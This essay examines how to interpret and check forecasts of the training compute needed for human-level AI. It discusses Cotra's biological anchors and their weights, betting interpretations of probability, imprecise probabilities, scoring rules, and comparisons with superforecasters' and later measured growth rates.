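One option is to call off the bet and return the stakes if nobody does the run. De Finetti used such bets to define conditional probability. But they measure the chance that the compute is enough *given that somebody tries*, which may be very different from the chance that it is enough. Suppose a company would do the 1e29 run in half the cases in which it would succeed, because smaller tests would look promising, and in 5% of the cases in which it would fail. Then the forecaster whose credence is 16% should pay $66 for a ticket on these terms. The price would match her credence only if the decision to do the run didn't depend on its chance of success, for example if a laboratory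 chose by lottery which old training recipes to scale up. A lottery might be feasible for small runs, but hardly for one that costs more than the world economy produces.

Forecasters could also bet on something observable that is related to the requirement, such as whether the first human-level system will use less than 1e29 physical FLOP. The price would then also depend on how fast they expect algorithms to improve. In the earlier example of a 2030 training run, two forecasters with the same curve for 2020 algorithms could put the chance that the run is enough at 27% and 94%. So if two forecasters' prices differ, an observer can't tell whether they disagree about the requirement or about the rate of progress.

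The stand-in can also be other people's opinions. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's long-term forecasts. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) points out that this works only if more effort brings people closer to the truth and they have no easier way of guessing what others will say. Once the organisers publish the median forecasts, later participants can copy them.

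The compute requirement is best treated as a parameter in a model that also predicts things people can bet on. Davidson's model has a hidden parameter of this kind, the constant but unknown chance that a year of research produces AGI. He shows that the model makes the same predictions if one replaces this parameter with a distribution over how many years AGI will take. He also compares someone who began with a 1 in 10 chance of success in the next year and has since seen ten failures with someone who began with 1 in 20 and has seen none. Both now put the chance of success next year at 1 in 20, and both will put it at 1 in 30 after ten more failures, so their beliefs are the same for any practical purpose.

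De Finetti proved that if someone's beliefs about a long series of trials don't depend on the order of the results, those beliefs are the same as if she had a probability distribution over an unknown constant chance. She can talk about the constant without assuming that anyone will ever observe it, because everything she says about it has consequences for the trials.

The compute requirement can get its meaning this way too. A distribution over the requirement, combined with forecasts of spending, prices and algorithms, gives a probability for each date, and people can bet on dates. But very different distributions over the requirement can give the same probabilities for dates. Suppose the illustrative curve had a median of 1e38 FLOP instead of 1e32 and were twice as wide, and compute grew tenfold every 1.3 years instead of every 2.6, still starting from 1e26. Every date would then have the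 same probability as before.

Bets on dates could not distinguish these two models, but bets on chip prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency could, because the models have different growth rates. So the compute requirement can be tested, but only as part of a model. A forecaster who gives a median of 1e32 FLOP without the rest of the model has claimed much less than it seems.

A credence can be meaningful even when no bet on it could pay. Nobody will find out whether Julius Caesar had an even number of hairs on his head when he died, but 50% still seems the right credence. Someone could measure it with Savage's urn by imagining a bet settled by an oracle that knows the answer. The oracle could answer the question about Caesar's hair, but the answer for the 2020 requirement might depend on which experts get the compute and what they try first. A bet on the requirement would need a rule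 for that case.

### What does "20% on this anchor" mean?

Cotra gave the short-horizon anchor a weight of 20%, but no real system will exactly match the description of that anchor or any other. If the weights were the probabilities that each anchor is literally true, they should all be close to zero.

Her explanation of the weights doesn't quite work either. She describes each one as the probability that the minimum compute is "distributed roughly as that hypothesis would predict", but the minimum is an unknown constant, so only someone's beliefs about it can have a distribution.

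A weight could instead be the probability that the requirement falls within the anchor's range. This fits Cotra's broad rule that any training run of about the right size counts. But the ranges overlap, so these probabilities could add up to more than 100%. For example, a successful run of 1e33 FLOP might fit the short-horizon, genome and medium-horizon anchors. Her weights, including the 10% for "none of these", add up to 100%, as if only one anchor could be right.

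They make more sense as probabilities that each anchor is the best guide to the requirement. Several models can all be false while one is still closer to the truth than the rest. The combined distribution then follows from an ordinary rule of probability:

P(R ≤ x) = sum over anchors of P(anchor is the best guide) × P(R ≤ x, given that it is)

The way Cotra built the curves supports this reading. For the lifetime anchor, she tried to assume that it was "the best biological anchor to work with" and then asked how much compute would be needed. She did the same for the evolution anchor, assuming it was the most informative one. She also weighed evidence against an anchor as one would weigh evidence against a hypothesis. For example, her correction at the low end of the distribution made the lifetime anchor less credible overall, so she gave it a lower weight.

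This reading still needs a standard for "best". Suppose the requirement turns out to be 3e33 FLOP, for a brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting several hours. The genome anchor gives the right number, but the medium-horizon anchor describes the right kind of model. Under Cotra's broad rule, the number matters more, so the genome anchor would count as best even though nothing about the system resembles a genome.

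Some of her choices look more like adjustments to the shape of the final curve. She says she raised the lifetime anchor by three OOM "somewhat arbitrarily". She left the evolution anchor where it was, even though she thought there were fairly straightforward ways to improve on evolution, such as smaller populations and a less noisy measure of fitness. Lowering it by several OOM would have put it below the long-horizon anchor, which seemed strange to her, and leaving it in place made up for computation she might have missed. She called this an "easy fudge".

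Cotra's weights are best understood as rough credences about which anchor is the best guide, applied to curves that she partly shaped by hand. She argued for each weight separately, so she clearly thought it made sense to ask whether 20% is right for the short horizon. That question would make no sense if the weights were only a device for shaping the total curve, because any other weights that gave the same curve would be just as good.

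### Averaging or multiplying

The economist David Roodman, who reviewed a draft of Cotra's report in April 2020, objected to the averaging itself. In a summary quoted in *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, he argued that the anchors contradict one another although they are all supposed to measure the same thing. A Bayesian with several uncertain measurements of one quantity multiplies their probability curves together at each point and rescales the result. Averaging the curves discards the information that they should agree.

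Averaging the anchors' curves can give a very different result from multiplying them. If two equally weighted anchors have medians of 1e31 and 1e38 FLOP, each with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, the average of their curves puts a 13% chance on a requirement below 1e29 FLOP. Multiplying them reduces that chance to 0.5%, because it gives a single, narrower curve with a median of about 3e34 FLOP and a standard deviation of 2.1 orders of magnitude. Roodman acknowledged that when two curves barely overlap, the product can be concentrated between them, where neither curve puts much probability. He mainly argued for trying to reconcile the anchors. He preferred one framework with two levels of training, in which a network's training corresponds to an animal's learning and the researchers' search for better designs corresponds to evolution.

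Commenters replied that the anchors are rival hypotheses. If a short-horizon network would be enough, the long-horizon anchor overestimates the minimum compute needed, and there is no reason to expect the true value to be halfway between them.

The commenters are right about the mathematics. Multiplying works for independent measurements, such as two people's readings of the same thermometer, but Cotra's anchors aren't independent. All but the evolution anchor depend heavily on her estimate of the brain's computing power, so multiplying them would count that estimate several times. But Roodman is still right that if the anchors disagree by up to 13 OOM, it's worth asking why before averaging them.

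### Are the numbers meaningless?

A critic can accept all this and still think the numbers are worthless. Narayanan and Kapoor make this case against estimates of the risk that AI will cause human extinction. They say a forecaster can convince a sceptic of a probability only by pointing to past cases, deriving the number from a theory, or asking people to trust her judgement.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor see no such reference class for extinction by AI. A forecast can also rest on a theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to large ones because they know how the frequency of impacts depends on size. Narayanan and Kapoor cite estimates that base the compute needed for AGI on the human brain as an example of a far weaker theory. They conclude that subjective probabilities are "feelings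 dressed up as numbers" when forecasters have neither past cases nor a good theory.

Their evidence is that the numbers vary widely. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median forecasting expert put it at 0.38%. The estimates of an AI expert at the 75th percentile and a forecasting expert at the 25th differed by a factor of at least 100, even after participants had spent months trying to persuade one another.

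Scaling laws extrapolate from small training runs much as astronomers extrapolate from small asteroid impacts. Astronomers can also estimate how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. Compute forecasts are weaker here, because scaling laws don't specify how much compute it would take to transform the economy. Cotra's anchors are an attempt to estimate that amount.

Any event belongs to many reference classes, each with its own frequency. A fifty-year-old smoker who runs marathons has one risk of dying when classed as a smoker and another when classed as a runner. In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), Hájek argues that this is a problem for every account of probability that is informative enough to guide action, though philosophers usually treat it as a defect of the frequency view. A pure subjectivist can avoid it by allowing any consistent set of credences,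 but then it's unclear why anyone should act on them.

Davidson faced this problem when he estimated the chance of AGI in the first year of research. The classes he considered included feasible technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, and technologies that transformed work and society. From these, he settled on a range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The low end gives a 1% chance of AGI by 2036, and the high end gives 9%. Hájek, a reviewer of Davidson's report, proposes treating all probabilities as conditional. AGI by 2036 would then have no single probability, only a different one for each body of information. He concedes that people still have to decide which of these probabilities to act on.

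So the objection applies to insurers too, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that the difference is one of degree. Their conclusion is narrower than the phrase about feelings suggests, because they don't object to forecasting as research or as a help to private decisions. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom has to be able to explain why, and can't do so with a number that nobody can justify. This is a complaint about justification, which a probability can lack even when its meaning is clear.

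Laplace gave odds of about a million to one that his figure for the mass of Jupiter was within 1% of the truth, but it was off by about 2%. Everyone could understand the odds, but they allowed only for random errors in the observations, not for a systematic mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no model can estimate the probability that the model itself is wrong, so forecasters have to guess it. Cotra's 10% for "none of these" is such a guess.

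*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to the essay by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that probabilities make forecasters accountable and work well alongside scenarios and qualitative predictions. In his February 2026 review of Cotra's forecast, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, addresses a blunter version of the objection, that probabilities are meaningless and only hide ignorance. He lists it among the "bad critiques" that everyone in the field gets.

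Alexander mainly argues that the forecast contained real information. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, about three times as fast as Cotra and Davidson had expected. With only that error corrected, Davidson's version of the model gives AGI in about 2030, close to what many forecasters now expect. Alexander also warns against concluding from a model's flaws that there is nothing to worry about, since the truth may be more alarming than the model. He treats such forecasts as small updates that turn "near-total uncertainty into merely partial uncertainty".

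This is good evidence that the exercise had content, because a meaningless forecast couldn't have been wrong in such a specific and correctable way. It is weaker support for the individual probabilities, because the error Alexander corrects was in the growth of compute and algorithms, and nobody has yet observed how much compute human-level AI requires. Agreement with what forecasters now expect is also weaker evidence than agreement with an event. Alexander can't tell whether the average of the anchors came out well by design or by luck.

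He also quotes a criticism that supports part of the charge of false precision. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research thought Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single values for important inputs such as algorithmic progress. Her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast. A wider, less precise distribution would have been more accurate.

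### A set of curves instead of one

Even a very wide distribution gives an exact probability for every amount of compute. Some philosophers therefore represent a person's beliefs by a set of distributions, an approach called imprecise probability.

*Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, by Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis, gives the example of an oddly shaped object with sides labelled A and B. Someone who has never seen it thrown might say that it has a 50% chance of landing on A. She might also give a 50% chance of heads to a coin she has tossed thousands of times. The single number doesn't show that she has much more evidence about the coin. If she uses a set of distributions instead, she can give the coin 50% and the object a range, such as 10% to 80%.

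A forecaster might accept every bell curve over the required compute that has a standard deviation of three OOM and a median between 1e30 and 1e34 FLOP. The chance that 1e29 FLOP is enough is then between 5% and 37%, and for 1e32 it is between 25% and 75%. But for 1e23 FLOP it is at most 1%, and for 1e40 it is at least 97%. Comparing these curves shows which conclusions depend on the exact choice of curve. The range of probabilities reflects a lack of evidence, so new evidence can narrow it, unlike the range that comes from the vagueness of "human-level".

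A range of probabilities can leave it unclear how to act. Suppose a government can spend $1 billion on preparations that will save $5 billion if a run of 1e29 FLOP produces human-level AI. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 20%, so at 16% the government should not prepare. If the range is 5% to 37%, preparing is worthwhile under some of the curves but not others.

Under a common rule called maximality, the government may choose any option unless some alternative is better on every curve in the set. Here it may prepare or not. If the preparations would save $50 billion, preparing would be better on every curve, and if they would save only $2 billion, it would be better on none. *Should you go with your best guess?* accepts that when beliefs are very imprecise, maximality permits a very wide variety of actions for someone trying to do what is best for the world as a whole.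 The essay blames this on the ambition of that goal, and argues that an awkward decision rule is no reason to adopt more precise beliefs than the evidence supports.

A more cautious rule is to choose the action with the best worst case. The government would then prepare, because on the most pessimistic curve doing nothing has an expected cost of $1.85 billion. But under this rule, whoever chooses the set of curves can reverse the decision by adding one extreme curve that almost nobody believes.

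Elga argues in *Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that a perfectly rational person would always have precise credences. His best-known argument uses two bets, one offered right after the other. Applied here, both bets would be on whether human-level AI arrives within 16 years, which has a chance of about 25% to 75% on the curves above if compute grows as before. The first bet loses $10 if it does and wins $15 if it doesn't. The second wins $15 if it does and loses $10 if it doesn't. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5.

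With a precise credence, at least one of the bets always looks good, because the first is worth taking below 60% and the second above 40%. But some of the imprecise forecaster's curves give 75%, where the first bet loses money on average, and others give 25%, where the second does. Maximality therefore lets her refuse both and give up a sure $5. She could avoid this by treating the bets as a package. Elga's challenge is to explain why refusing the first bet should oblige her to take the second, when her beliefs and the second bet's terms are the same as if she had taken the first.

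A forecaster who refuses to weight Cotra's anchors is left with a set of distributions. The chance that 1e29 FLOP is enough would be more than half on the lifetime anchor and close to zero on the long-horizon anchor, which is almost useless to a government. The weights are the least certain part of her report, but they make it usable. It would be more sensible to keep them than to drop them, and to recalculate the result with other defensible weights, such as one-third instead of 80% for the long-horizon network or anything that needs less compute. The imprecision matters only if the decision changes, in which case whoever makes the decision needs to know that it depends on a judgement about the anchors.

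## How can a forecast that resolves once be checked?

The usual way to check a forecaster is to compare her probabilities with what happens. She is calibrated if the events she gives a particular probability happen about that often. In an example from *Proper Scoring Rules*, a page of statistics notes, a calibrated forecaster gives a 90% chance of snow on each of many days, and it snows on about nine in ten of them.

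Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts, so a single forecast can't show it. If someone gives a 16% probability only once, to the claim that 1e29 FLOP is enough for human-level AI, then either 0% or 100% of their 16% claims will come true. Ten forecasts are not much better. A perfectly calibrated person who gives 70% to each of ten independent claims will still see five or fewer come true about 15% of the time. Someone whose 70% claims come true only half the time will see seven or more come true about 17% of the time. With 100 claims, the two are easy to tell apart, because the first person should see about 70 come true and the second about 50, each give or take 5.

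The same check works for distributions over quantities. If a forecaster gives an 80% range for each of 100 quantities, about 80 of the ranges should contain the true value. The illustrative distribution, with a median of 1e32 FLOP and a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude (OOM), would provide just one of those 100 ranges, roughly 1e28 to 1e36 FLOP.

A calibrated forecaster can also be useless. If it snows on a tenth of winter days, someone who forecasts a 10% chance of snow every winter day is calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to drive.

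### The logarithmic score

A scoring rule grades a forecast once the outcome is known, and it rewards forecasters for being informative as well as calibrated. Under the logarithmic rule, the score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome, and higher scores are better. With natural logarithms, a forecaster who gave the outcome 84% scores −0.17, and one who gave it 16% scores −1.83. Scores range from minus infinity, for giving the outcome 0%, to 0, for giving it 100%.

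*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a scoring rule proper if a forecaster maximises her expected score by reporting what she believes, and strictly proper if any other report gives her a lower expected score. The logarithmic rule is strictly proper. Suppose she thinks there is a 16% chance that 1e29 FLOP is enough. Her expected score under this rule is −0.44 if she reports 16%, −0.52 if she reports 5%, and −0.49 if she reports 30%.

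Some simple scoring rules lack this property. Suppose a tournament awards a forecaster points equal to the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred. If she believes an event has a 16% chance, she expects 0.73 points for reporting 16% and 0.84 for reporting 0%, so the rule rewards her for reporting a more extreme probability than she believes.

Forecasting websites use proper scoring rules. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), Metaculus uses the logarithmic score, while Good Judgement Open uses the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The Brier score's penalty is limited, but the logarithmic score's penalty grows without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero. This matters for a distribution like Cotra's, which gives roughly zero probability to anything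 below 1e23 FLOP.

For a quantity such as the compute requirement, the score is the logarithm of the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the true value. The height depends on the unit of the axis, so a score means little on its own, but the difference between two forecasters' scores is the same in any unit. Cotra's distribution would be awkward to score if the true value turned out to be very high, because her 10% for "none of these" isn't assigned to particular amounts of compute.

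### Two forecasters and one result

Suppose forecaster A holds the illustrative distribution, and forecaster B holds one of the same shape centred on 1e36 FLOP. The requirement then turns out to be exactly 1e30 FLOP.

This value is two-thirds of a standard deviation below A's median and two standard deviations below B's. At this value, the height of A's curve is 0.106 per OOM and the height of B's is 0.018, which give logarithmic scores of −2.24 for A and −4.02 for B. A's curve is about six times as high as B's, so anyone who had considered the two equally credible should now give A a probability of about 86%.

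That is evidence, but only about which of the two to prefer. Suppose a third forecaster, C, had been far too confident, with a median of 1e30 FLOP and a standard deviation of half an OOM. C beats A by more than 7 to 1 on this result, but if the requirement had been 1e32 instead, A would have beaten C by about 500 to 1. We can't tell from one result whether C knew something or was lucky, or whether A's 80% ranges usually contain the truth.

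The result can also favour the person with the worse forecast. A gave a 25% chance that the requirement would be above 1e34 FLOP, the midpoint between the two medians, and B would then have scored better. Human-level AI has only one compute requirement, but if A and B had disagreed in the same way about seven independent quantities, A would have expected to lose the overall comparison only about 4% of the time.

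A single result can still discredit a forecast. A gives odds of about 30,000 to 1 against a requirement of 1e20 FLOP or less. If the requirement turned out to be that low, it would be fair to conclude that her distribution was badly wrong.

### What a first success would reveal

Training a human-level system only sets an upper bound on the compute required. Even if a company did it with 1e30 FLOP and the algorithms of 2020, we would learn only that the requirement is at most 1e30 FLOP, not its exact value.

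A gave a 25% chance to a requirement of at most 1e30, and B gave 2.3%, so the ratio is about 11 to 1. This upper bound is stronger evidence for A than an exact value of 1e30 would be, because it leaves open much lower values, and each OOM further down favours A by another factor of 1.6. If someone later established that the requirement was exactly 1e30, the ratio would fall back to 6 to 1, and if it was 1e28, the ratio would rise to 14 to 1.

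| What people learn about the requirement | A's probability | B's probability | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1e30 FLOP | 25% | 2.3% | 11 to 1 for A |
| Between 1e29 and 1e30 FLOP | 9.4% | 1.3% | 7 to 1 for A |
| More than 1e30 FLOP | 75% | 98% | 1.3 to 1 for B |

In reality the company will use the algorithms of its day, so someone has to convert its FLOP into 2020 units. Suppose the first success comes in 2035 and takes 1e28 physical FLOP. If algorithms have improved 100-fold since 2020, the 2020 requirement is at most 1e30, and the evidence favours A by 11 to 1. If they have improved a million-fold, the requirement is at most 1e34, and the ratio is only 3 to 1. Plausible rates of progress can differ by more than this, as the earlier example of a 2030 run showed.

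The arrival date has the same problem. If effective compute starts at 1e26 FLOP, and A expects it to grow tenfold every 2.6 years while B expects tenfold growth every 1.5 years, both give even odds of arrival within about 15 years. If human-level AI then arrives in year 15, both can say it came on schedule. Companies' records would show how much physical compute they had bought, but the date alone can't distinguish a high requirement met through fast algorithmic progress from a lower one met through slower progress.

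### What a failure would reveal

Failed runs could supply the missing lower bound. If a run of 1e29 FLOP had failed before the run of 1e30 succeeded, the requirement would lie between the two, as in the middle row of the table.

But a failure on its own is weak evidence. Suppose a run of 1e30 FLOP with 2020 methods fails. If enough compute would have guaranteed success, the failure shifts the odds towards B by a factor of only 1.3, because failure already had a 75% chance under A. If the team had only a 50% chance of getting the design right, the factor drops to 1.13. If nobody was trying to produce a human-level system, the failure provides no evidence.

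This limits what we can learn about the anchors from large training runs. Suppose a company trains a model to predict the next word and finds that the model can't run a business. This doesn't test Cotra's long-horizon anchor, which describes training on tasks that take about a year. To test it, the company would also need a suitable training environment and a training method that works with such slow feedback.

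### Scoring the inputs

A date forecast compares the requirement, R, with C(Y), the largest run anyone can afford by year Y. People can measure most of C(Y) every year, so it is natural to score that half of the forecast first.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares inputs to Cotra's model with superforecasters' median answers from the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Superforecasters are people with excellent records in earlier tournaments. Of the 80 who took part, 31 or 32 answered each question that matches one of Cotra's inputs.

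| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8e18 in 2025 | 7e17 in 2024 |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Time for that cost to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

The questions don't match exactly. The superforecasters predicted retail chip prices, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that big companies get. On algorithms, the tournament asked only about image classifiers, on which Cotra also expected faster progress.

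With the superforecasters' figures instead of her own, Cotra's model gives a 20% chance, rather than 46%, that the compute for transformative AI is affordable by 2050. The median date moves from 2050 to around 2090. Slower growth in spending accounts for more of this change than any other input.

Some of the forecasts could soon be checked. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimates showed that FLOP per dollar had already passed both forecasts, so Cotra's higher figure was certain to be closer. The cost of the largest run had also passed the superforecasters' $35 million, though the forecasts were only months old. These errors arose partly because some participants had used outdated data and predicted that the lowest price of compute would be higher in the future than it already was.

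None of this tests Cotra's requirement distribution, which the comparison takes as given. According to the write-up, her model is very sensitive to that distribution. If the requirement is low enough, even the slow growth predicted by the superforecasters is consistent with transformative AI arriving very soon.

### Crox's report card

John Crox made a fuller check in 2025 by comparing the growth rates in Davidson's model with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Scott Alexander reported the results on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026 and also applied them to Cotra's forecast. Effective compute had grown about 10.7-fold a year, compared with a predicted 3.6-fold.

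Cotra and Davidson came close on how fast spending would grow and prices would fall, but they left out that training runs would get longer, which added a little. Physical compute grew about 3.6-fold a year, while their figures imply roughly 2.8-fold. The match between 3.6 and the predicted total is a coincidence. Algorithms improved about 3-fold a year instead of the predicted 1.3-fold, which accounts for around three-quarters of the shortfall on a log scale.

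Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other component of her model. The rate in her main source, Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, was only 1.7-fold a year even before she adjusted it downward. Her poor result on this input is therefore weak evidence about the quality of her requirement distribution, which she had thought about for longer.

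Crox's figures show that C(Y), the largest affordable run measured in 2020 FLOP, grew much faster than Cotra and Davidson expected. Forecasters A and B can both accept this without changing their minds about R. If C(Y) grows 3.6-fold a year from 1e26 FLOP, A gives even odds of arrival within about 11 years and B within 18. If it grows 10.7-fold a year, the figures are 6 and 10 years. Faster growth shortens both waits by the same proportion, but A and B still disagree about the requirement by four OOM.

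Faster growth without the arrival of human-level AI gives some evidence about R, but not much. Alexander puts GPT-3's training in 2020 at about 1e23 FLOP. Growth of 10.7-fold a year for five years brings this to around 1.4e28 in 2020 FLOP. A gave a 10% chance that this would be enough, and B gave 0.4%. Even if everyone agrees that no system trained by 2025 was human-level, and that developers made a serious attempt at every scale, the odds shift towards B by a factor of only 1.1.

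The grade itself has two further problems. First, the 3-fold improvement in algorithms is an estimate that people still dispute. If Epoch AI's later best guess of 10-fold a year is right, effective compute grew about 36-fold a year, and the forecasts were much further off. Second, Cotra entered growth rates as single values, so there is no probability to score. Her single rate, taken literally as a distribution with all its probability on one number, would score minus infinity.

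Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) also separate these parts in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND. They rate trends in compute as a highly robust signal and specific arrival dates as a weak one, though the ratings measure how consistent and independent the signals are, not how accurate. (Language models did most of the drafting, which the human researchers directed, checked and revised.) The researchers add that people act on forecasts. Moore's law began as an observation about chips, and the industry then used it as a plan. A correct forecast of compute growth may therefore have helped to cause that growth, whereas no forecast can change how much compute a fixed method needs.

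### Records on other questions and past dates

A forecaster who has done well on hundreds of other questions deserves more trust than one who hasn't, but it is unclear how far that trust extends. Sarma and colleagues point out that someone can be well calibrated on whether a model will score above 90% on a named test within a year, and badly calibrated on when AI will reach human level. For the latter question, there is no evidence on how to weigh AI researchers' knowledge of the field against superforecasters' skill at forecasting.

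The tournament's superforecasters had earned their title on questions that resolve within months or a few years, and two of their forecasts about compute failed almost at once. This is only a small reason for caution, because two forecasts of related quantities are far too few to judge them by, and their forecast of faster algorithmic progress proved more accurate than Cotra's.

An analyst could also apply the forecasting method to a past date. For example, they could pretend it is 2012, use brain-based anchors to predict how much compute various abilities would take, and compare the predictions with the amounts actually needed.

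Testing the method on existing abilities, rather than waiting for human-level AI, lets researchers measure the compute requirement separately from the rate of algorithmic progress, at least for abilities that take little compute to reproduce. They can retrain old designs at several sizes and measure how much compute each one needs, as Hernandez and Brown did when they measured progress since AlexNet. If the true values fell within the method's 80% ranges in eight cases out of ten, that would be evidence that the method is calibrated on abilities of this kind.

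But the analyst already knows the answers, and the method leaves her a lot of freedom. To predict the compute for a StarCraft program, she must first decide which animal's brain is comparable, and she would find it hard to ignore which choice gives the right number. Someone else would have to set the rules for choosing before she looked at the data. Real past forecasts are no more reassuring. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like predictions that had already failed.

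### Milestones along the way

Capabilities short of human level will arrive first, and they are more direct evidence about the compute requirement than growth rates are. Crox used them this way when he reran Davidson's model. Faster growth alone moved the date of full automation from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also lowered the requirement from 1e36 to 2e32 FLOP, in terms of 2022 algorithms, and with both changes the model gives AGI in about 2030.

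He guessed that the AI systems of 2024 could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and estimated that the best of them had used around 1e27 FLOP of effective compute. In Davidson's model, going from 1% of tasks to 100% takes six orders of magnitude more effective compute. Going from 2.5% to 100% takes about 5.3, which gives 2e32 FLOP.

This is a sensible way to learn about R, but the result depends mainly on the gap, which nobody has measured. In Crox's pessimistic scenario, the 2024 systems can do 1% of the tasks and the gap is eight orders of magnitude, so the requirement is 1e35. A and B could agree about what AI can do today and still hold their different medians, because they disagree about how much harder the remaining tasks are. Sarma and colleagues make a similar point about uneven progress. A system that beats people in 80% of domains could be very close to AGI or very far from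 it, depending on what is in the other 20%.

Alexander draws a different conclusion from milestones. He considers Cotra's anchor based on a horizon of seconds "ruled out" because METR's tests show that AI systems can do most tasks that take a person seconds, and many that take hours, yet these systems haven't transformed the economy.

That seems premature. Cotra's horizon describes the tasks used in training, while METR's describes the tasks a finished model can complete. If anything, a model that learned mostly by predicting one word at a time and can now do tasks that take hours is evidence that training on short horizons can produce the ability to do long tasks. The short-horizon anchor also has a median of 1e31 FLOP, and by Crox's growth figures the largest runs of 2025 were still more than two orders of magnitude below that in 2020 terms.

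Milestones would help most if forecasters committed to predictions about them in advance. Cotra estimates that it takes about 2e25 FLOP to train a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person. This is a good example because it uses the same formula as her main anchors and concerns a training run that companies can afford. Checking it would still require a precise list of games and a limit on which algorithms count.

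Checking three milestones may also provide little more information than checking one. If A's median is two OOM too high for AI that can do 20% of tasks, it is probably too high for 40% and 60% as well. The tests that define the milestones also have less room to measure further progress as models improve. On MMLU, a broad test of expert knowledge, GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86% in 2023.

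### Checking that the numbers fit together

Some mistakes in a forecast can be found before the outcome is known. After the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3.75% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but only a 3% chance of this happening before 2100. Any year before 2070 is also before 2100, so the second probability should be at least as high as the first. The experts were less consistent, giving 16% by 2070 and 10% by 2100. If the same people answered both questions, at least some of them must have contradicted themselves.

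A coherence test can also show where a disagreement lies. With the superforecasters' figures for prices, spending and algorithms, Cotra's model gives about a 35% chance that the compute for transformative AI is affordable by 2070. When asked directly for the chance of transformative AI by then, the superforecasters gave 3.75%, even though their criterion of 15% growth is easier to meet than Cotra's. They haven't contradicted themselves, because they never accepted her requirement distribution or her assumption that affordable compute leads straight to transformative AI. If the requirement accounted for the whole difference, its median would have to be about four OOM higher, assuming a distribution as wide as the illustrative one. It would be useful to ask the superforecasters whether they believe the requirement is that much higher.

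Other people can also check a forecast by repeating its calculations. Sarma and colleagues say that independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the influential compute-based models, look for coding errors or test other assumptions. Such a check would catch errors like the one in Cotra's video-game calculation.

These checks can only find faults in a forecast, so passing them doesn't show that it is accurate. For example, A and B both hold coherent distributions, but at least one is centred far from the truth.

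### The clarity test

Several of these checks fail because the question has no definite answer. Decision analysts, who help organisations make choices under uncertainty, use the clarity test to catch such questions before anyone gives a probability. The test uses an imaginary clairvoyant who knows every event and measurable quantity, past and future, but has no judgement of her own. A question passes if she could answer it without asking what it means. Ronald Howard wrote in *Decision Analysis* (1988) that the test "makes sure we know what we are talking about".

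The European Food Safety Authority has a similar rule for the questions it puts to experts. *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* explains that the quantity should be observable in principle and that the question should specify the place or period and the units.

"How much compute does human-level AI need?" fails at once. The clairvoyant would ask what the system has to do, how cheaply, with which algorithms, and who decides whether it has succeeded. She would also ask whether "need" means the amount that somebody uses or the least that would have worked. If it means the least, she may be stuck, because she knows everything that happens but not what would have happened otherwise. A question she could answer is much longer:

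> Before 2028, a named institute will draw up a secret set of 1,000 remote-work tasks and publish a procedure for grading them. This question is about the first AI system to complete at least 80% of the tasks before 1 January 2050, without human help and with at most 1e19 FLOP for each hour a professional would need. How many FLOP did its developer use to train it, counting pre-training, reinforcement learning and any teacher model trained for the purpose, but not experiments or failed runs? If no system qualifies, the answer is "none".

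The tasks and the pass mark replace the term "human-level", and the grading procedure makes meeting the standard an observable event rather than a matter of judgement. Forecasters could give a probability distribution over the answer, including some probability for "none", which could then be scored with the logarithmic rule.

But the new question is about how much compute the first success uses, so the score would depend on A's and B's forecasts of algorithmic progress as well as their views on the 2020 requirement.

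A forecaster who cares about the 2020 requirement needs a different question:

> In 2028, a named laboratory will follow the training recipe in a named 2020 paper, with a fixed dataset and a fixed rule for choosing the settings. It will train five models at each of four levels of training compute: 1e22, 1e23, 1e24 and 1e25 FLOP. What is the lowest level at which at least three of the five models score 60% or more on a named test?

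This also passes, and it excludes later algorithms. At the price Cotra expected for 2025, the largest models would cost under $3 million each, so a laboratory could afford to repeat the exercise with many tests. After enough questions, somebody could check how well calibrated forecasters are about fixed-algorithm requirements. Their record would only cover abilities that a model can reach with 1e25 FLOP, and A's median for human-level AI is ten million times larger.

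## What is the distribution good for if its target is loosely defined?

Cotra estimated the 2020 requirement only as a step towards estimating a date. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thinks we can learn almost nothing about the date from this step.

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) is a dialogue between Yudkowsky and a series of forecasters, ending with an imaginary Open Philanthropy. He argues that when AGI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. In his view, only the first has been charted well, and not knowing either of the others is enough to make the forecast unreliable.

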